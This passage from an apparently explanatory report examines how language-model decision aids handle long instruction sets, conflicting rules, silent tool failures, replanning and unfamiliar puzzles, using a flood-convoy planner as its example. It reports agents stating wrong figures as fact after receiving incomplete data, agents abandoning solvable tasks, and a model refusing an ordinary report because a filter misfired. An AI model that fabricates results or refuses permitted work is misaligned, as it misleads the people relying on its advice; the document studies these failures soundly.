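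Newer models look up facts well in long inputs. Eliav filled prompts with invented facts about a fictional world, and all five models tested answered almost every direct question correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens. When asked to confirm a false figure, the models seldom agreed with it, but they declined to answer more often as the text grew. Sonnet 5 declined 15 per cent of the time with 2,000 tokens and 79 per cent with 512,000. Haiku 4.5 reached 90 per cent at 128,000. If a dispatcher asked a decision aid to confirm a weight limit, it might reply that it had too little information, even though the limit was in the prompt.

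Long prompts also tend to have branches, such as "if the north bridge is closed, go to rule 14". *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an Emory University thesis, reports 10,000 tests of six open models on quiz questions. Accuracy fell by up to 72 per cent when the models had to jump between instructions instead of following them in sequence. Between a third and three fifths of the failures came from following instructions in the wrong order rather than from lacking the knowledge to answer. Stronger commercial models, which the thesis did not test, may handle branches better.

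### Rules that conflict

Two sensible rules can conflict in a situation that nobody anticipated when writing them. Suppose the convoy planner's prompt requires a delivery to every camp each day, in addition to its weight rule for bridges. The planner can follow both rules until a flood cuts all four bridge limits to 15 tonnes, too low for any loaded truck. The prompt gives no order of priority, so the model has to break one rule unless it stops and reports the conflict.

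The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,485 for 55 rules and 19,900 for 200. Nobody is likely to check them all by hand, and some conflicts involve three rules or appear only under certain conditions.

Vasileva tested 15 models on 444 prompts whose rules no answer could satisfy together. All the models showed the same preferences about which rules to follow. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, they included the word 73 per cent of the time and never kept to the ban. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers that add up to a given total, they kept to the ban 91 per cent of the time and never met the total.

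Because of that regularity, anyone who has tested a particular pair of rules can predict the behaviour, but it would be hard to guess beforehand, since the requirement took precedence in one conflict and the ban in the other. A developer who wrote both the delivery rule and the weight rule could not infer from these results which one a model would drop, and the wrong choice might put a truck on a bridge that cannot hold it. Stating the priority in the prompt would settle this conflict but add another rule.

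### Rules that defeat their purpose

A model can also follow a rule correctly and still produce a bad plan. The weight rule treats every loaded truck as weighing 18 tonnes. A truck carrying only a few boxes of medicine might weigh 12 tonnes and could safely cross a 15-tonne bridge, but a model that applies the rule as written would leave the medicine at the depot. The developer chose the 18-tonne figure to protect the bridges, and it worked on ordinary days. COA-GPT's requirement that every unit receive a command has the same weakness when a unit would do best to do nothing.

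Benchmarks also suggest that rules can crowd out the task they were meant to serve. When o3 had to include 500 words from a list, it wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from that list. The reports scored too low for coherence to pass as plausible business documents. Most of the models that Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested kept their reports coherent, so the load did not make incoherence inevitable. Eliav found a more extreme case in Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 or more rules in certain formats, many of its responses contained no essay, only what appeared to be a fragment of its own rule-checking.

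In Arize's test, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly refused to write the business report, apparently because a safety filter outside the prompt misfired on combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" in the list. Longer lists were more likely to contain such a combination. Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary and retry many requests before it could measure how well the model followed the instructions.

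These examples are only indirect evidence about decision aids. The benchmarks score whether an answer satisfies a rule, so a model that sensibly made an exception would lose marks. For example, a planner that sent the light truck across the bridge would fail such a test, even though the dispatcher would probably want it to take that route.

### Sensitivity to wording

A developer also has to choose how to word each rule, and models can respond differently to two versions with the same meaning. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, studied this in advice to a president during a fictional crisis over Taiwan. They scored how far two answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones, and treated anything above 0.25 as a real difference in content. Swapping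 words for synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37.

In the first test, five models each received the same prompt repeatedly at the default temperature (randomness setting) of 1.0. Every model's answers differed from one another by well over the threshold. One GPT-4 answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while another recommended a hotline between the two countries and $200 million for automated defences.

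The next experiment turned off random sampling and varied the wording instead. It used two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt, mixed to make 20 prompts with the same meaning. Answers to these prompts still differed by more than the threshold. Turning off random sampling therefore does not guarantee consistent advice if two officers describe the same crisis in different words.

Shrivastava and colleagues write in their abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but their detailed results do not support this for prompts with the same meaning. Rewording caused significantly less inconsistency than sampling at a temperature of 1.0. It caused about as much as sampling at 0.2, a low setting, or less in GPT-4's case. Larger changes, which included a different crisis or a different role for the model, had effects closer to sampling at 0.6 or 0.8 for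 most models. (These comparisons leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its settings were not comparable.)

A crisis may have several reasonable responses, so different advice is not always worse, and the score did not measure quality. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. The result mainly gives developers a reason to retest old cases after rewriting a rule, because a change meant to fix one answer could alter others. Layout seems to matter less. Eliav presented the same rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose and a table, and found little consistent difference, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 or more rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

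### How much detail to include

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) warns against two opposite mistakes. Some engineers write complex conditional logic into a prompt to force exact behaviour, which makes the prompt fragile and hard to maintain. Others give guidance too vague to show the model what they want. Anthropic recommends instructions specific enough to guide the model but flexible enough to leave room for judgement. It also recommends a small set of varied, typical examples rather than "a laundry list of edge cases".

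Anthropic adds that a minimal prompt isn't necessarily short, because the model still needs enough information to behave as intended. It suggests starting with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then adding instructions and examples where tests reveal failures. Developers who follow this advice still add text in response to mistakes. The main difference from the usual repair is that they add a general instruction or a typical example instead of a rule for each odd case. The post draws on Anthropic's experience with customers and gives no experiment comparing the two approaches.

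Arize draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its test, arguing that prompts can now be "extremely detailed" and that the main limits are cost and speed. But it acknowledges that including words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general. Vasileva's results with the same model, GPT-5.5, show how much this difference matters, since a convoy plan involves more than mentioning every bridge.

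The case for detailed instructions is strongest in routine work, and it does not depend on Arize's test. When conditions were abnormal 5 per cent of the time, the first ten rules, a page of text, raised coverage from 60 to 91 per cent. Many rules also contain information that a model cannot deduce, such as the relief agency's private colour code or a shop's decision to allow cancellations for only two reasons. The planner for Shanghai's disease control centre beat hand-made plans partly because its developers had stored the official response actions. If such details were left to the model's judgement, it would answer inconsistently or guess confidently about policies it has never seen.

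There is less reason to include rules that restate what a capable model would do anyway, or rules for rare combinations. In the earlier calculation, a rule for one pair of abnormalities covers about one case in 600. Even if the model would otherwise get that case wrong every time, the rule improves the tool's overall accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about one in 600 of the other answers. A developer would need thousands of trials to detect a side effect that small. Some errors may be worse than others, though, and an agency could reasonably accept a few more badly formatted tables to prevent one truck from driving into the river.

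## What happens when something unexpected occurs during a plan?

A rule in the prompt helps only if the model detects that it applies, and there may be little sign that anything has changed. Suppose the convoy planner has already sent half its trucks when the north bridge collapses, but the database still lists the bridge as open. A good planner has to detect the problem, identify it, and drop the part of the plan that relied on the bridge. Then it must find another route or report that none exists.

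Most of the evidence comes from agents, models that call tools such as databases and booking services and act on the results themselves. Researchers make a tool fail and record what the agent does next. These agents, like the customer-service agents in τ²-Bench, are not decision aids, but a decision aid that looks up road data depends on its tools in the same way.

### Announced and silent errors

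In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading, and introduced one of four faults into a tool call in each test run. Three of the faults produced an error message: the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an error message and 58.8 per cent of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of undisturbed runs in which the call had succeeded.

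The three announced errors call for different responses, yet the models detected each of them about equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. Some of the silent errors probably left no evidence, which may also explain part of the gap between announced and silent errors. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but an agent cannot tell from a hotel price alone that it is 20 per cent too high.

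False alarms are a problem too. If one tool result in 50 were silently wrong and the models behaved as they did in this experiment, only about 4 per cent of the problems they reported would involve a wrong result, and a dispatcher would soon stop reading the warnings.

An announced error is strong evidence of a fault because a working tool rarely produces one. Evidence of a silent error is usually weaker. Suppose one in 1,000 bridges listed as open is actually down, and a driver reports that the road ends at the river. The driver would send this message 90 per cent of the time if the bridge was down and 1 per cent of the time if it was standing, perhaps after a wrong turn. The message then multiplies the odds that the bridge is down by 90, which raises the probability to about 8 per cent. A planner that always acts on the most likely state of the bridge would keep the route. A better planner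 would suggest phoning someone near the bridge, because a call is far less trouble than four stranded trucks.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used real files and databases to study what agents do with bad data. They ran four agents 2,100 times, assigning one of nine faults to each run. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6 to 26 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The rate was highest, 38.3 per cent across all four, when a tool was set to return incomplete data. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750.

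When the system refused access to a file, by contrast, the agents gave a false answer in 15.3 per cent of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1 per cent. A refusal contains no figures that an agent could mistake for an answer. In 91 per cent of runs where the data came back incomplete or garbled, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and builds on it.

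In a test by Kraishan, telling models to check their results did not help them notice more silent errors. A line added to the prompt told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6 per cent of silent errors without the line and 59.6 per cent with it. Other models or a more specific instruction might do better.

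The two studies' results on whether reasoning helps seem to conflict, but they may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when they removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. However, Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent treated it as a problem in its written response, so a reasoning model may sometimes have worked around a fault without mentioning it. That would still be a weakness in a decision aid, because the person making the decision would not learn of the problem.

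Kraishan also found that silent errors hardly changed the final state of the simulated services. If the agent only reads a wrong value, the error affects what it tells the user, but the files or bookings can still end up correct. Such errors matter in a decision aid, because advice is all it produces. *MAADBENCH* by Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tests ways to detect errors made by groups of cooperating agents. In that study, 7.7 to 30.4 per cent of failed actions came in puzzles that the agents still solved, so checking only the outcome would have missed them.

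### Four kinds of disturbance

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze to test how agents recover. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. The tasks have four levels, with 100 tasks in each:

- **C1:** a single chain of tool calls, with no alternative if one fails.
- **C2:** a step with a substitute, which may be one tool or several.
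- **C3:** a sequence of tools that a different sequence can replace.
- **C4:** several such choices in one task, with solutions that average 11 calls.

Zhu and colleagues ran each task undisturbed and with four kinds of disturbance.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The tool reports that it is busy. The agent should try again. | The tool reports that it no longer exists. The agent should use another, or stop if there is none. |
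| **Silent** | The tool returns a wrong result once. The agent should call it again. | The tool returns wrong results every time. The agent should use another, or stop if there is none. |

The silent errors in ToolMaze included negative prices, weather for Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing, and a count of ten items beside an empty list. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated these errors to make them obvious to any reader, so missing one is harder to excuse than missing an error in Kraishan's experiment.

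The benchmark has three measures. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes, or correctly stops when no solution remains. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the disturbance, and measures how often it responded with a valid strategy. The recovery cost penalises wasted calls. If the agent needed at least *c\** calls to finish after the disturbance and made *c*, the cost is

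1 − *c\** / *c*

for a successful run and 1 for a failed one. An agent that succeeds in eight calls when four would have been enough has a cost of 0.5.

Each agent received either a standard prompt or one that warned of failures. With the warning, the agent had to check whether results were complete, sensible and usable for the next step. If no tool could complete a required step, it had to stop and report which step had failed.

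| Success rate, without → with the warning | Undisturbed | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 → 55.5% | 36.5 → 44.3% | 22.8 → 25.3% | 9.5 → 9.3% | 7.3 → 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 → 44.5% | 42.3 → 48.8% | 18.8 → 24.0% | 3.3 → 9.5% | 2.3 → 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 → 74.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |
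| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 → 68.0% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 → 76.3% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 → 68.8% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |

With the warning, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 55.5 per cent of undisturbed tasks, but only about 9 per cent of tasks with either kind of silent error. The warning raised its success rate by nearly 8 percentage points when the tool announced a temporary error. Its success rates on silent errors barely changed, and with 400 tasks for each rate, chance could easily explain the differences. The model therefore became better at retrying a tool that reported a failure, but telling it to check results did not help it deal with bad ones.

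The warning helped other models much more. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 49 per cent of tasks in which it just had to call a busy tool again. With it, the model completed 75.5 per cent, almost as many as when nothing went wrong, and its average recovery cost fell from 0.49 to 0.23. The model already had the ability to recover, but the standard prompt had not brought it out. The warning also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with temporary silent errors from 6.8 to 43.3 per cent. No model in the table lost more than 2.5 points on undisturbed tasks when given the warning.

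Even with the warning, the nine models tested recovered from silent errors much less often than from announced ones. Their average recovery rate for temporary errors was 81 per cent when the error was announced and about 28 per cent when it was silent. For permanent errors, the rates were 38 and about 18 per cent. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on undisturbed tasks but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher, though six models are too few to establish a general rule.

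GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks and were also among the models tested. This could have given them an advantage over the others, but it would not explain why their own scores fell so far when a tool failed.

### Leaving a blocked route

Finding an alternative is a separate skill from noticing an error. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill by giving agents 830 questions about databases, along with 4,450 functions they could search for and call. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In the disturbed runs, the function for the agent's first route stopped working and returned a plain message that it was unavailable and the agent should try another.

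| Questions answered correctly | First route open | First route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

The models lost between 37 and 45 per cent of their original accuracy, even though the message described what had happened. They could often use an alternative function they were given, but had trouble finding one among thousands. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues skipped the search and supplied only the three functions that could solve a question, blocking one of them barely affected Qwen 2.5's accuracy, which fell much further when they added dozens of irrelevant functions.

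Any planner should also lose some accuracy when its first choice of route is blocked, because that route was probably the easiest one for it. A control in which only the second route was ever available would show how much of the drop came from the interruption itself. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar weakness in two Llama 3.1 models and two newer ones, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task had an alternative way to reach the answer, but when the system refused access to a file, the agents found the answer only 6.6 per cent of the time across all four models. Their honest admissions of failure were far better than false answers, but they gave up on tasks that were still possible. If the convoy planner reported that no route existed, a dispatcher would need to know how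 many routes it had tried.

In Kraishan's experiment, agents seldom kept repeating the same failed action. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of runs, but they nearly always changed the details of the call. They made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2 per cent of runs.

### Knowing when to stop

ToolMaze's C1 tasks show that models are bad at stopping when no route remains. The tools in these tasks form a single chain, so if one fails permanently, the right response is to halt and explain. With the standard prompt, no model succeeded in more than 9 per cent of these tasks, even though the tool announced the failure. In one case where the failure was not announced, a model recognised that the data was corrupt and still called the next tool.

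The standard prompt is partly responsible, since it instructed agents to complete every sub-task and didn't mention stopping. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the announced cases rose from 9 to 60 per cent. GPT-5.5's recovery rate on them reached 86 per cent, but on C3 tasks, where another route did exist, the warning lowered its recovery rate from 11 to 5 per cent. The warning may have led it to stop before looking for that route. Developers who add such an instruction should therefore test it on cases that can still be solved as well as on those that can't.

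Models also differ in how long they persist. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only functions that could not answer the question, Llama 3.3 gave up much more readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally failed to recognise that the task was impossible. When the task was solvable, correct answers took fewer turns than wrong ones.

Permission to stop works best when the model also has a reason to stop. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), researchers attached warnings to suspect tool results. With the warnings alone, agents still gave wrong answers 70.1 per cent of the time. When a short addition to the prompt also let them answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2 per cent, although it ranged from 0 to 59 per cent between models. The same addition had no effect without a warning. The convoy planner's developer would therefore need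 to give the model a way to report doubt and add a check that shows it when to doubt.

### A prompt that starts with the anomaly

Some failures to replan come from how the prompt presents the problem. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models with Refined Prompting* (Guo, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system in which ordinary planning software works out the movements. The system calls a language model only when the robot meets an anomaly that its own routines can't resolve. The model then writes a new goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and the software plans how to reach it.

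The tests covered three kinds of anomaly. In *object loss*, the robot can't find the thing it needs, which may be on another table, in a drawer or under a basket. In *action blocking*, something is in the way, such as food already in the microwave. In *state change*, an object changes unexpectedly, as when an apple gets dirty on its way to the fridge. When the model failed, it often sent the robot to search the same area again or wrote goals with syntax errors that the planning software could not use.

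Their remedy splits the request into two prompts. In the first, they give the model only the information about the anomaly and ask for a solution in ordinary words. In the second, they add the robot's possible actions, the state of its surroundings and the required format, and ask the model to turn its first answer into a formal goal.

| Share of valid goals | Object loss | Action blocking | State change |
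|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one prompt | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, anomaly first | 82% | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 70% | 44% | 100% |
| GPT-4, anomaly first | 100% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4 could evidently solve nearly all these problems, but it did worse with a single long prompt. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing distracting context. But the two-step method also gives the model a second call to revise its answer, and it separates solving the problem from writing in a strict format. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement. Testing two calls that both contain the full context would help distinguish them.

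The experiment was small, with ten object-loss situations and five of each other kind, and experts judged whether the goals would work. The full system then completed one simulated task and one with a real robot arm. In every case, the robot's own software detected the problem, so the language model started with an accurate report of what was wrong. The result shows that prompting can repair the later steps of a response, but the convoy planner would not receive such a report about a bridge still listed as open.

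### From failed tools to fallen bridges

Tools also fail silently outside benchmarks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* reports that 11 of 15 public research data services silently gave a wrong response to at least one plausible mistake in a request, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter or cutting a page of results short. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points to another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which runs agents on live services instead of using artificial faults, so the agents encounter real usage limits and mismatched data formats.

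A collapsed bridge still listed as open is closest to ToolMaze's permanent silent error, because querying the database again returns the same false status. It is harder to notice than a negative price, which is obviously wrong, because most bridges are listed as open on most days. To detect the error, the planner must connect the listing with information from elsewhere, such as the driver's message. The ToolMaze scores may therefore overstate how well planners handle such errors in the field.

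These results may be too pessimistic in other respects. The agents worked alone, whereas a dispatcher can phone a driver, recognise an odd route or overrule the plan. Zhu and colleagues also disturbed the same tasks in every possible way, so their average scores give rare faults as much weight as common ones.

The simulated faults are also simpler than most emergencies. Kraishan's faults occurred once per run, and later calls worked normally. In a flood, several faults can occur at once, so the planner may lose both its alternative route and its means of checking. Kraishan also made sure that a fault never left the simulated service partly changed. But when the north bridge falls, six trucks may already be on the far side with half the food, and the new plan has to start from there.

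## Do stronger models cope better with unfamiliar problems?

Many of the weakest results so far come from models that developers have since replaced. If brittleness were only a fault of early models, the best systems of 2026 should perform well on unfamiliar problems. Researchers have tested this by disguising familiar planning puzzles and by giving models games whose rules they must discover by playing.

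### Planning without the familiar words

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) addressed a weakness in early claims that language models could plan. Most of those claims relied on common-sense tasks, where a model might be planning or might be retrieving a plan from its training text. PlanBench uses the kinds of formal puzzles used in planning researchers' competitions. Its "mystery" version keeps a puzzle's logic but replaces its words.

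A mystery version of the convoy problem might call a truck a "plim" and a bridge an "orvek" but leave every rule about them unchanged. The new names would not affect a program that works only from the rules, but a model that relies on what it has read about trucks would no longer be able to use that knowledge.

The models of the time fell well short even on ordinary PlanBench puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that some early models solved no disguised tasks. They tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, on much harder problems. Their block puzzles have up to 477 blocks and some plans run past 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's usual block puzzles have at most five blocks and can be finished in 16 steps.

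Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of eight puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and checking software rejected invalid plans. Conventional planning programs attempted the same tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced the names of all objects, actions and relationships with random strings.

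| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | no limit |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 1.06 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 1.00 |

The last column is the brittleness ratio *H/D*, here the score with ordinary names divided by the score with random ones. The random names do not make the tasks inherently harder, since the logic is identical and the conventional planner solves the same number in both versions.

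GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes when random names replaced the ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, lost 41 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6 per cent. Stronger models were not always more robust, since GPT-5 solved more tasks with ordinary names than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost a larger share of them. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little. On one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

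In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight disguised puzzles from their structure and never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised puzzles and from 141 to 134 on the rest. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more on the puzzles it did not recognise. It may still have drawn on training with puzzles that it never named.

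The models also produced valid plans much longer than those on which Shojaee and colleagues' models had failed. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator puzzle. A model has an even chance of completing a plan that long only if it makes a mistake on no more than about one step in 2,500.

The planning prompt's two worked examples always came from other puzzles. In the household tests by Verma and colleagues, nearly every attempt with this kind of mismatch had failed. The newer models may be better at transferring what they learn from an example. The planning prompt also defined every permitted action, unlike the basic household prompt.

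It is less clear whether the best model now plans better than conventional software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved just 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall and was ahead on only four of the eight puzzles. On Rovers, where several vehicles must be coordinated to collect samples and send back data, it solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. On Transport, the puzzle closest to the convoy planner's work, the scores were 30 and 33. The conventional programs typically finished within seconds on one processor core, while the models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

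Corrêa and colleagues think the models' advantage is that they can handle ordinary language, incomplete specifications and new kinds of problem without engineering work. Their experiment did not test this, because every task came with a complete formal description. A disguised puzzle is therefore more like the relief agency's colour code, which the prompt explains, than the single-lane bridge, which the prompt does not mention.

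### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At every turn, the model sees the current grid and chooses one of at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The model gets no rules, including what the keys do or how to win.

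Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions.

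The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. Private reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

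When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the strongest available models scored below 1 per cent on it, and the best scored 0.50 per cent after a rescoring in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by these two models, which did no better. AI coding tools did much of the analysis, and a person checked the findings.

The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and scored zero. In the Bayesian account of prompting, the model gave the known game too high a prior probability and used its moves to test the wrong theory.

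A model could also pass an easy level while misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered. Similarly, a convoy planner that ignored the weight rule would pass its early trials as long as every bridge could carry a loaded truck.

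Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra under the same basic conditions. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

Before the release, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. With software that suited it better, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot work out a situation that nobody described to them.

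### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation when it grows too long.

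| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the last column probably mean nothing, but the difference between the columns is far too large to dismiss. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which come from different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

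OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

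OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra agree with the company's explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, also allows general settings like these that are available to every customer, but rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark.

OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in context, so a harness that discards that reasoning creates a distribution shift regardless of the puzzle. A developer who sends each of the dispatcher's messages to the model as a fresh request could cause the same kind of loss without changing the prompt.

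The results also make it harder to separate interface limits from model limits. At maximum effort, the model fell about 37 points short of a perfect score with the Standard harness, and a change of software removed 36 of those points. Yet ARC Prize states that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, so a model that took perfect notes could in principle score 100 per cent. By that reasoning, the whole shortfall is a model limit. For someone building a decision aid, the cause of the shortfall matters less than how easily it was fixed.

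Better software does not explain all of the progress. Astra in the plain harness scored far higher than Sol did with OpenAI's preferred settings, although the two played different sets of games.

### Practice for the test

Once a benchmark's format is public, developers can train models for it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, by accident or design, with two earlier benchmarks in the series, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. With enough repetition, the invented puzzles could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in a private test set.

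As evidence, the paper quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning from an official test. The model correctly matched colours to the benchmark's number code, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

Something similar may have inflated the ARC-AGI-3 scores. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model released long enough after the benchmark's publication for its developers to target the format. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3.

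In a Witness game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Similarly, the small networks that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained could handle lines and waves separately but not an equal mixture of the two.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The improvement seems real, but it is probably smaller on other unfamiliar problems than the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest.

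Sol scored 13.3 per cent on ARC Prize's public games and 7.8 per cent on the private games used for official scores, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Training on the public games could explain the difference, but so could chance, since there are only 25 of them.

Skill gained through heavy practice is still real skill. A model that had practised on a million varied convoy problems might plan convoys well in most floods. But developers train models on problems they expect to matter and can check automatically, and few are likely to include a truce that opens one bridge to one company's drivers.

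### From a game to a recommendation

Both kinds of test omit part of a decision aid's task.

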